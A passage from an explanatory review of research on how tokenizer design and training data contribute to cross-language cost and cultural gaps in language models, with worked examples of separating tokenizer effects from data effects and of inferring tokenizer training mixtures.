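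| Language | Start, bytes | Start, new encoding | Final, bytes | Final, new encoding | Final, bytes, older rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 101 | 200 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Arabic | 179 | 200 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Hindi | 251 | 200 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 50.6 |
| Thai | 268 | 200 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 42.6 |
| Japanese | 274 | 200 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.5 |

After merging, the encoding made almost no difference. These languages all had enough text for BPE to merge the bytes of their common characters, which removed their initial disadvantage regardless of encoding. The splitting rules mattered far more in Hindi and Thai. Both languages write many vowels as marks attached to a consonant. The older rules split words at these marks, and BPE cannot merge across a split.

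The new encoding should help most in scripts with hardly any merges, but Land and Arnett didn't test any of these scripts. An Adlam letter would take at most two tokens instead of four. If English still averages four letters per token, the rough estimate of Adlam's premium would fall from 16 to 8.

They also stopped BPE from joining a whole character to part of the next one. In one Thai tokenizer with a vocabulary of 64,000, 42,831 tokens combined characters this way. The restriction removes nearly all of these tokens and generally makes the tokenized text slightly shorter.

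Land and Arnett trained no language models, so their evidence covers only how many tokens text takes. Meister and colleagues trained models with three tokenizers that use this encoding, but their 25 matched pairs include none of these.

### Vocabulary size and merges across spaces

*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* studies 7,000 single-language tokenizers, and its results show why it helps to test a remedy as well as look for correlations. At one vocabulary size, the similarity between a tokenizer's training text and the test text was the best predictor of a language's token count, explaining 24% of the variation. The share of spaces in the text explained 16%.

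The researchers then changed each of these. For seven languages with especially high token counts, including Burmese, Khmer and Maltese, they rebuilt the tokenizers on text translated from or into English, so that its content matched the English training text. Token counts fell by only about 1%, so differences in content can't have been the main cause of the high counts.

Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language, so that all reached the same target token count, considerably narrowed the gaps between languages. The variance in token counts was 85% lower in the researchers' test, although the comparison group seems to have pooled tokenizers of several sizes, which would exaggerate the reduction. Giving every language the same larger vocabulary size lowered token counts but left the gaps about as wide.

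SuperBPE, an algorithm that allows merges across spaces, lowered the average token count and narrowed the gaps between languages. Its tokenizers can have single tokens for "New York" and for Vietnamese *sinh viên* ("student"). Languages that use more spaces were still at some disadvantage.

This study trained no language models either. When Meister and colleagues replaced BPE with SuperBPE, average bits per byte rose by 0.013, even though longer tokens normally let a model read more text in the same number of tokens. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* suggests a possible reason. A model does a similar amount of computation for each token, so it does less computation on the same content when tokens are longer. By the same argument, the extra tokens in an Amharic sentence make it more expensive to process but also give the model some extra computation.

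### A separate tokenizer for each language

In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) built a separate 8,000-entry tokenizer for each of 21 languages so that the languages would not compete for merges. They then combined the entries into one vocabulary of under 120,000 tokens, in which a string that several languages share appears only once. The language of a text determines which tokenizer splits it, and the model looks up the resulting tokens in the combined vocabulary. If the language is unknown, an automatic detector can select the tokenizer.

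Each language can then have its own splitting rules. Most current tokenizers have a rule that splits English contractions such as "I'd". In Turkish, this rule cuts *Türkiye'de* ("in Turkey") into "Türkiye", "'d" and "e", which breaks up the ending *-de*. The French tokenizer keeps *l'école* ("the school") together, so it can become a single token.

In billion-parameter models, token counts improved in all 20 languages other than English. Performance improved in 18 of the 21 languages, mostly in those with complex words or non-Latin scripts. English performance stayed about the same, even though the tokenizer's vocabulary had far fewer English entries than usual.

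This improvement doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that equal tokenizer shares made prediction worse. Altıntaş and Raffel changed the splitting rules and the vocabulary together, so the more equal vocabulary may not have caused the improvement. Their 21 languages also don't include Tamil or Bengali, which were harmed most when Meister and colleagues reversed the shares.

A smaller experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence of cause. The researchers trained tiny models to add numbers written as words, such as "eight hundred and forty-five+five hundred and forty-five=". Every language had the same sums, so none had less to learn from, but the languages form number words differently. German, for example, writes 545 as the single word *fünfhundertfünfundvierzig*.

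The study compared a byte tokenizer, ordinary BPE tokenizers built on all the languages together, and separate tokenizers for each language combined into a vocabulary of 1,999 tokens. In the seven languages where the choice mattered most, the separate tokenizers did at least as well as the byte tokenizer. The joint BPE tokenizers did much worse in languages with complicated number words. A tokenizer can therefore create an accuracy gap between languages even when the training content is identical. The size of the effect may be different in ordinary text, since number words are a very small and regular part of a language.

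### Models that read bytes or learn where to cut

The addition test shows that bytes can be better than a badly fitting vocabulary. A byte model has no vocabulary that favours frequent words, but it still needs more steps for scripts with long UTF-8 codes. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes two attempts from 2024 to fix this. MYTE assigns short byte codes to meaningful parts of words, which makes sequence lengths much more equal across languages but requires a dictionary of those parts for each language. MAGNET uses a separate component for each script to learn where to cut the byte sequence, then combines the bytes in each segment before the main model processes them.

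Some newer byte models group bytes into patches according to how hard the next byte is to predict. Predictable stretches become long patches, and the model spends more of its computation on the parts that are harder to predict. In the current version of their paper, Foroutan and colleagues say that no one has studied how evenly these patches treat languages.

Patches may still divide languages unevenly. If the component that estimates predictability has seen little Khmer, it will probably find Khmer bytes hard to predict and cut the text into more patches. Khmer would then take more computation because of the training text, even though the model has no vocabulary.

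### Vocabularies that leave room for later languages

Developers often want to add a language to a model they have already trained. Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, tested whether it helps to include that language in the tokenizer from the start. They divided 62 languages into European, Asian, and Middle Eastern and Indic groups, and trained each model mainly on one group. Some models used a tokenizer built only for that group, and others used a "universal" tokenizer built on all 62 languages. Both kinds of tokenizer had 250,000 entries.

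The researchers then trained the models further on a mixture that included all the language groups, and used another AI model to compare their answers with reference answers. In languages outside the original group, the universal tokenizer raised the models' win rate by an average of 18.9 percentage points. The largest gains for the three groups of models were in Persian, Hindi and Vietnamese, at 22 to 26 points. In the original languages, the difference was 0.3 points. Translation also improved.

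Part of the gain could come from the training text rather than the tokenizer. For the models with the universal tokenizer, 5% of the original training mixture was in the additional languages, while the other models got English instead. Abagyan and colleagues report that the universal tokenizer still helped significantly without this text, so the tokenizer is a likely cause of at least some of the gain.

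The universal tokenizer sometimes led to slightly worse results. Before the additional training, accuracy on a reading test in the Middle Eastern and Indic group was 36.5% with the universal tokenizer and 38.1% with the group's own tokenizer.

Meister and colleagues found that covering a language in the tokenizer made prediction worse if the model never trained on that language. Abagyan and colleagues' results are compatible with this because their model trained on text in the new languages and could learn what their tokens mean. The two studies' findings on equal weighting are also consistent. Abagyan and colleagues weighted languages partly by how much text each had, which gave better reading scores than equal weights in 21 of 27 European languages.

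### Adding tokens to a finished model

If the original tokenizer covers a language badly, developers can add tokens for it later, either by extending the vocabulary or by replacing entries that the model rarely uses. They give each new token a starting vector, and then have to train the model on text in that language so that it learns to use the new tokens. Comparing the model before and after therefore mixes the effect of the new vocabulary with the effect of the additional training text.

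*Efficiently Adapting Pretrained Language Models To New Languages* (2023) separated the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data for Hungarian. The researchers replaced some of GPT-2's tokens with Hungarian ones and trained the model on equal parts Hungarian and English. They also trained a version with the original tokenizer on the same data. The new tokenizer needed far fewer tokens for Hungarian, and the model that used it did as well or better on both Hungarian and English tasks.

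Extending an existing tokenizer can have a limited effect. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, but the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43, perhaps partly because the implementation was simple. Building a new tokenizer on French, English and some program code worked better. The result, Baracoda FR, has the same vocabulary size as Tekken but needs 11.5% fewer tokens for French and 3.7% fewer for English. However, it needs 30 to 38% more tokens than Tekken for Spanish and German, and about twice as many for Chinese.

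Serval also tested how much French a tokenizer's training data needs, and found that a modest share gave most of the benefit. Each test tokenizer had 50,000 entries and was trained on the same total amount of French and English parliamentary text, with only the share of French varying. The token premium for French fell from about 1.82 with no French in the training text to 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%.

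With French text alone, the premium fell to about 0.75, mostly because English needed many more tokens. Serval did not train a language model with any of these tokenizers, so it is unknown whether they would make a model better at French.

### Little evidence about dishes and names

The redesigns have been tested much better for cost than for cultural behaviour. Foroutan and colleagues came closest to testing cultural behaviour, because one of their 12 benchmarks, INCLUDE, tests regional knowledge, but they averaged its results with the others, so the effect on regional questions isn't visible. Abagyan and colleagues used 200 open-ended prompts translated from an English collection. Better answers to these prompts show that a model has become more useful in Persian or Hindi, but the same model could still suggest lasagna for an Arab family's dinner.

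A redesigned tokenizer could also reduce one form of asymmetry while increasing another. If parity-aware BPE gave makloube its own token, a model might choose the dish more often in a gap-filling test. But if Naous and Xu are right about large Arabic vocabularies, the model might also find the dish harder to recognise. A test of only one ability would miss the effect on the other.

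## How to tell a tokenizer effect from a data effect

To find out whether a new tokenizer changes how a model handles dishes and names, researchers have to vary the tokenizer and the training text independently. Ideally, they would train four models, one for each combination of two tokenizers and two training corpora, and measure the same cultural gap in all four.

Suppose a developer wants to know why a model recognises Western dishes better than Arab ones in Arabic text. They have two similar corpora, but corpus 2 contains more writing about Arab food than corpus 1. They build tokenizer A on corpus 1 and tokenizer B on corpus 2, with the same algorithm and vocabulary size, so any difference between the tokenizers' results is a tokenizer-data effect. To measure a tokenizer design effect, they would build both tokenizers on the same text with different algorithms. The gap is the accuracy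 on Western dishes minus the accuracy on Arab ones, in percentage points. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 | Points removed by corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer A | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Tokenizer B | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Points removed by tokenizer B | 3 | 5 | |

Moving from A1 (tokenizer A with corpus 1) to B2 (tokenizer B with corpus 2) removes 11 points. Changing only the tokenizer removes 3, and changing only the data removes 6. The other 2 points are the *interaction*, which appears only when both change. For example, a token for makloube might help little until the training text has enough recipes for the model to learn what the word means.

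Developers who collect new text often build a new tokenizer on it too, so they have only A1 and B2, which aren't enough to work out the 3, 6 and 2.

### Why no single percentage is right

The tokenizer's share of the 11-point improvement depends on which change comes first. Changing the tokenizer first removes 3 points, and changing the data then removes 8. Changing the data first removes 6 points, and changing the tokenizer then removes 5. The tokenizer's share is therefore 27% or 45%.

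Averaging over both orders gives 4 points for the tokenizer and 7 for the data, or 36% and 64%. This splits the 2-point interaction equally, which is a reasonable convention, but neither change produces those 2 points alone. A team that can't change from corpus 1 gains 3 points from tokenizer B, while a team that has already collected corpus 2 gains 5. Because the useful number depends on the decision, it is better to publish all four gaps.

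Percentages make even less sense when the two effects have opposite signs. This happened when Meister and colleagues gave Tamil the largest tokenizer share and also varied the training mixture. The table shows the change in Tamil's bits per byte relative to the first model. Higher values are worse.

| Tokenizer | Original mixture | Mixture with more Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 0 | −0.052 |
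| Largest share for Tamil | +0.267 | +0.181 |

Averaged over both orders, the tokenizer raised the score by 0.250 and the data lowered it by 0.069. The total change was 0.181, so the tokenizer's share would be 138% and the data's share −38%.

No published study seems to have crossed tokenizers with training data and measured a cultural outcome. In *TokEval*, Meister trained models with many tokenizers on two corpora, one all mathematics and code, but mostly gave the two sets of models different tests. Altıntaş and colleagues varied the tokenizer but used one training mixture for their main comparison. *IndoBias* (2026) measured social bias while training an Indonesian model from scratch on web text, Wikipedia and news, but compared only the corpora.

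### Keeping the four models comparable

Changing the tokenizer can also change the text a model trains on. The same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text, and the software that feeds text to the model may discard some of it. In Meister and colleagues' experiments, this software packed documents into sequences of 2,048 tokens and discarded whatever didn't fit, which was between 30% and 44% of the text, depending on the tokenizer. With a tokenizer built only on English, Tamil's share of the text the model trained on was 41% below its share of the mixture. When the team retrained some models on equal amounts of text, one of their 25 comparisons between tokenizers reversed. Researchers should therefore record how much text in each language every model trains on.

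Chance also affects the interaction more than the other effects, because its estimate combines the errors of all four models. Suppose the gap varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run per combination, the averaged tokenizer effect has a standard error of 1 point, but the interaction has a standard error of 2 points, which is as large as the interaction. Four runs per combination would halve both standard errors.

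That would take 16 models, about an eighth as many as Meister and colleagues trained. Models of that size would be good enough for a gap-filling test, but recognition tests need stronger models, so retraining for those would take much more compute.

### Matched pairs within one model

If retraining is too expensive, researchers can compare how a finished model handles different entities. They pair two dishes or villages whose names appear equally often in the training text and have the same number of meanings, but are split by the tokenizer into different numbers of tokens.

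Comparing one-token names with split names could test Naous and Xu's explanation for why models have trouble with Arab place names. If a single token causes errors by combining two meanings, models should make more errors on one-token names than on split names when both are ambiguous, but not when both have only one meaning. Researchers should count the meanings of the whole name, not of its fragments.

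Matching assumes that the two names are alike in every other way that affects the model. This is hard to ensure because frequency largely determines which strings get tokens, so if two equally frequent names have different token counts, there must be another reason. One name may also appear inside longer words, as "Ben" does in "Bengal", which helps it get a token but may also give that token other uses. Or the tokenizer's training text may have contained one name far more often than the model's did, which could leave its token under-trained. A regression discontinuity design reduces these problems.

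Comparisons between tokenizers need matching too. Meister found that models predicted ordinary text in 31 languages worse with tokenizers that split more of the names in program code, with a correlation of 0.57. Among the 19 tokenizers that used plain BPE, the correlation was only 0.17, so differences between algorithms probably explain most of the link.

### The same entity in two languages

Testing a village's name in both Arabic and English changes how the text refers to the village, but not the village itself. Subtracting the gap between Arab and Western names in English from the same gap in Arabic also removes any difficulty that affects both groups of names equally. For locations, 13.6 points of Llama-3.3-70B's 14.9-point gap in Arabic remain after this subtraction and are therefore specific to Arabic.

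The comparison doesn't show that the tokenizer causes those 13.6 points, because other things also differ between the languages. In English, Arab names lose their second meanings and gain capital letters, and the model has read different texts about them. The English test is also easier. The comparison is more useful for ruling out complete ignorance of a place than for explaining why the model fails in Arabic.

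If the outcome is a probability instead of accuracy, comparisons between languages depend on the unit of text being scored. *Apples to Apples* (2026) trained a separate model for each language on parallel text and found that several common length adjustments made these comparisons biased. Comparing the total surprise of whole sentences with the same meaning gave more consistent results.

### Splitting the same word differently

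A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. Researchers can give a model مقلوبة as two tokens instead of one and test whether it then recognises the dish. This changes only the split, not the word, its meanings or anything the model has learned.

*Broken Tokens* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models perform on 20 English benchmarks when the text is split into tokens in unfamiliar ways. The table shows how much of their normal performance three instruction-tuned models kept.

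| Model | Random splits (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The test assumes that splitting a word after training has the same effect as splitting it throughout training. Lesci and colleagues avoided this test because accuracy may fall only because the tokens are unfamiliar to the model.

An improvement is much stronger evidence, because it happens despite the unfamiliar tokens. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, so the usual split must have caused many of the errors. If splitting مقلوبة helped Llama find the dish, while similar splits didn't help with dishes that have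 unambiguous names, that would be good evidence that the single token was causing the problem.

A test is harder to interpret when it finds no consistent change, as in Elle's character-by-character test of dialects, because the usual tokens may already have shaped what the model learned. In that test, a simple classifier could still tell from a model's internal state which dialect the input was in, with at least 86% accuracy. But the two dialect versions contain different words and spellings, so this doesn't show that the model treats either dialect worse.

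Forced splitting can fail completely on models that have only been pretrained. When a prompt was split into characters, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote misspelled nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the odd splits as spelling mistakes, which base models then imitate. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers, largely fixed this. The test therefore works best on instruction-tuned models, but that tuning may already have changed their cultural behaviour.

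### Tracing an entity in the training text

If the training text is public, researchers can count how often a dish or village appears and read what the documents say about it. If two dishes appear in the same number of informative documents but the model handles one much worse, the amount of training data is unlikely to be the reason.

Tracing can't easily show that rarity caused an error, because a rare name is also less likely to have its own token. Researchers also have to count each meaning of a word separately, and a sample may miss a rare meaning. If one occurrence of جديدة in 10,000 refers to the village Djedida, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of missing the village. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one mention, researchers would need to read about 30,000 occurrences. Searching for the word near "village" or the name of the country would be faster, but would miss some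 mentions.

### What a merge list reveals about closed models

Companies that keep their training text secret often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the order of a BPE tokenizer's merges reveals the mixture of text the tokenizer was trained on, because each merge joins the pair that was most frequent in that text at that step.

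The toy corpus of "tea", "ten" and "çay" shows how this works. Suppose someone knows only the merge list (t + e, te + a, te + n) and has separate samples of English and Turkish. In the English sample, three-quarters of the words are "tea" and a quarter are "ten", while every Turkish word is "çay". Let $E$ be the unknown English share of the words. Each merge beat the pairs in "çay", so each sets a minimum for $E$:

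| Merge | What it implies | Minimum English share |
|---|---|---|
| t + e | $E \ge 1 - E$ | 50% |
| te + a | $0.75E \ge 1 - E$ | 57% |
| te + n | $0.25E \ge 1 - E$ | 80% |

The true share is 89%. In a longer list, the first Turkish merge would also set a maximum, because the Turkish pair must have been more frequent at that point than every remaining English pair.

For many languages, the condition at step $t$ is

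$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m_t} \ \ge\ \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of language $i$, $m_t$ is the pair that the tokenizer merged, and $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in the sample of language $i$ after the earlier merges. Samples never match the original text exactly, so no set of shares may satisfy every condition. A *linear program*, a standard optimisation method, finds the shares that violate the conditions least.

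In tests with known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It grew to about 1.7 points when Hayase and colleagues used samples from Wikipedia for tokenizers built on other web text. An error of that size could matter a lot for a language with a small share of the mixture.

An estimated 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. By the same estimates, Arabic made up 1.6% of the text for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.8% for Tekken, the tokenizer introduced with Mistral NeMo. Tekken's larger share of Arabic may help explain why it had the lowest Arabic token premium in Serval's comparison.

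The method estimates the mix of text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the mix used to train the model. For Meta's first Llama model, Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's training text, but Meta reported 4.5% for the model's. The estimates also divide text by language, so they can't show how much of the Arabic text was about Egyptian food. And the method needs an ordered list of merges, which Unigram tokenizers don't have.

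### Changes after pretraining

A cultural gap may come from *post-training* rather than from the tokenizer or the pretraining text. This later stage uses example answers and people's preferences between answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that post-training created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, but also improved models' abilities in several languages.

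Newer work suggests that instruction tuning can shift models in different directions, depending on the model and on what researchers measure. *Location Not Found* (2026) compared base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. In every model family, the tuned versions leaned more towards the United States, although they tended to treat other places more evenly. *Whose Norms* (2026) examined conflicts between cultural norms and a person's preferences. Instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen more likely to put the person's preferences first, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms.

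Even training meant to improve cultural alignment can distort a model's answers. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that 53.8% of people answered "Trust somewhat" to a survey question about trusting people of another nationality, while nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time.

A model normally keeps its tokenizer during post-training, so comparing a base model with its tuned version shows how much post-training changes the gap. In the crossed experiment, researchers should measure all four models before post-training or give all four the same post-training. The second option separates tokenizer and data effects less well, because the tokenizers may also split the post-training text differently.

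### Properties of the language and flaws in the test

Arabic has no capital letters, and many Arab place names are ordinary words. Both facts hold for all four models in the crossed experiment, so they can't by themselves explain why the gap fell from 15 points to 4. But they could explain some or all of the remaining 4 points.

Different models also tend to do badly in the same languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues compared how seven models' scores ranked the languages in each benchmark. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.75. When agreement is high, a quirk of one tokenizer is unlikely to be the cause. The cause could still be a difficult language, a shortage of web text that affects every developer, or a badly translated test.

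Results can also depend on the benchmark. On the reasoning tests, 46.3% of the variance came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, more than came from differences in the models' overall ability. A cultural gap found with one benchmark may therefore not appear with another.

The unit of measurement can change the result even when the test stays the same. Meister and colleagues found that Chinese was most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer when measured in bits per byte, but Bengali and Tamil were more sensitive when measured in bits per sentence. Researchers who measure preference should likewise check whether the gap appears both when they multiply the probabilities of an entity's tokens and when they average them.

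Native speakers should take the test too. If they can't tell from a sentence whether جديدة names a village or means "new", a model's wrong answer is weak evidence of a problem with its tokenizer or training text.
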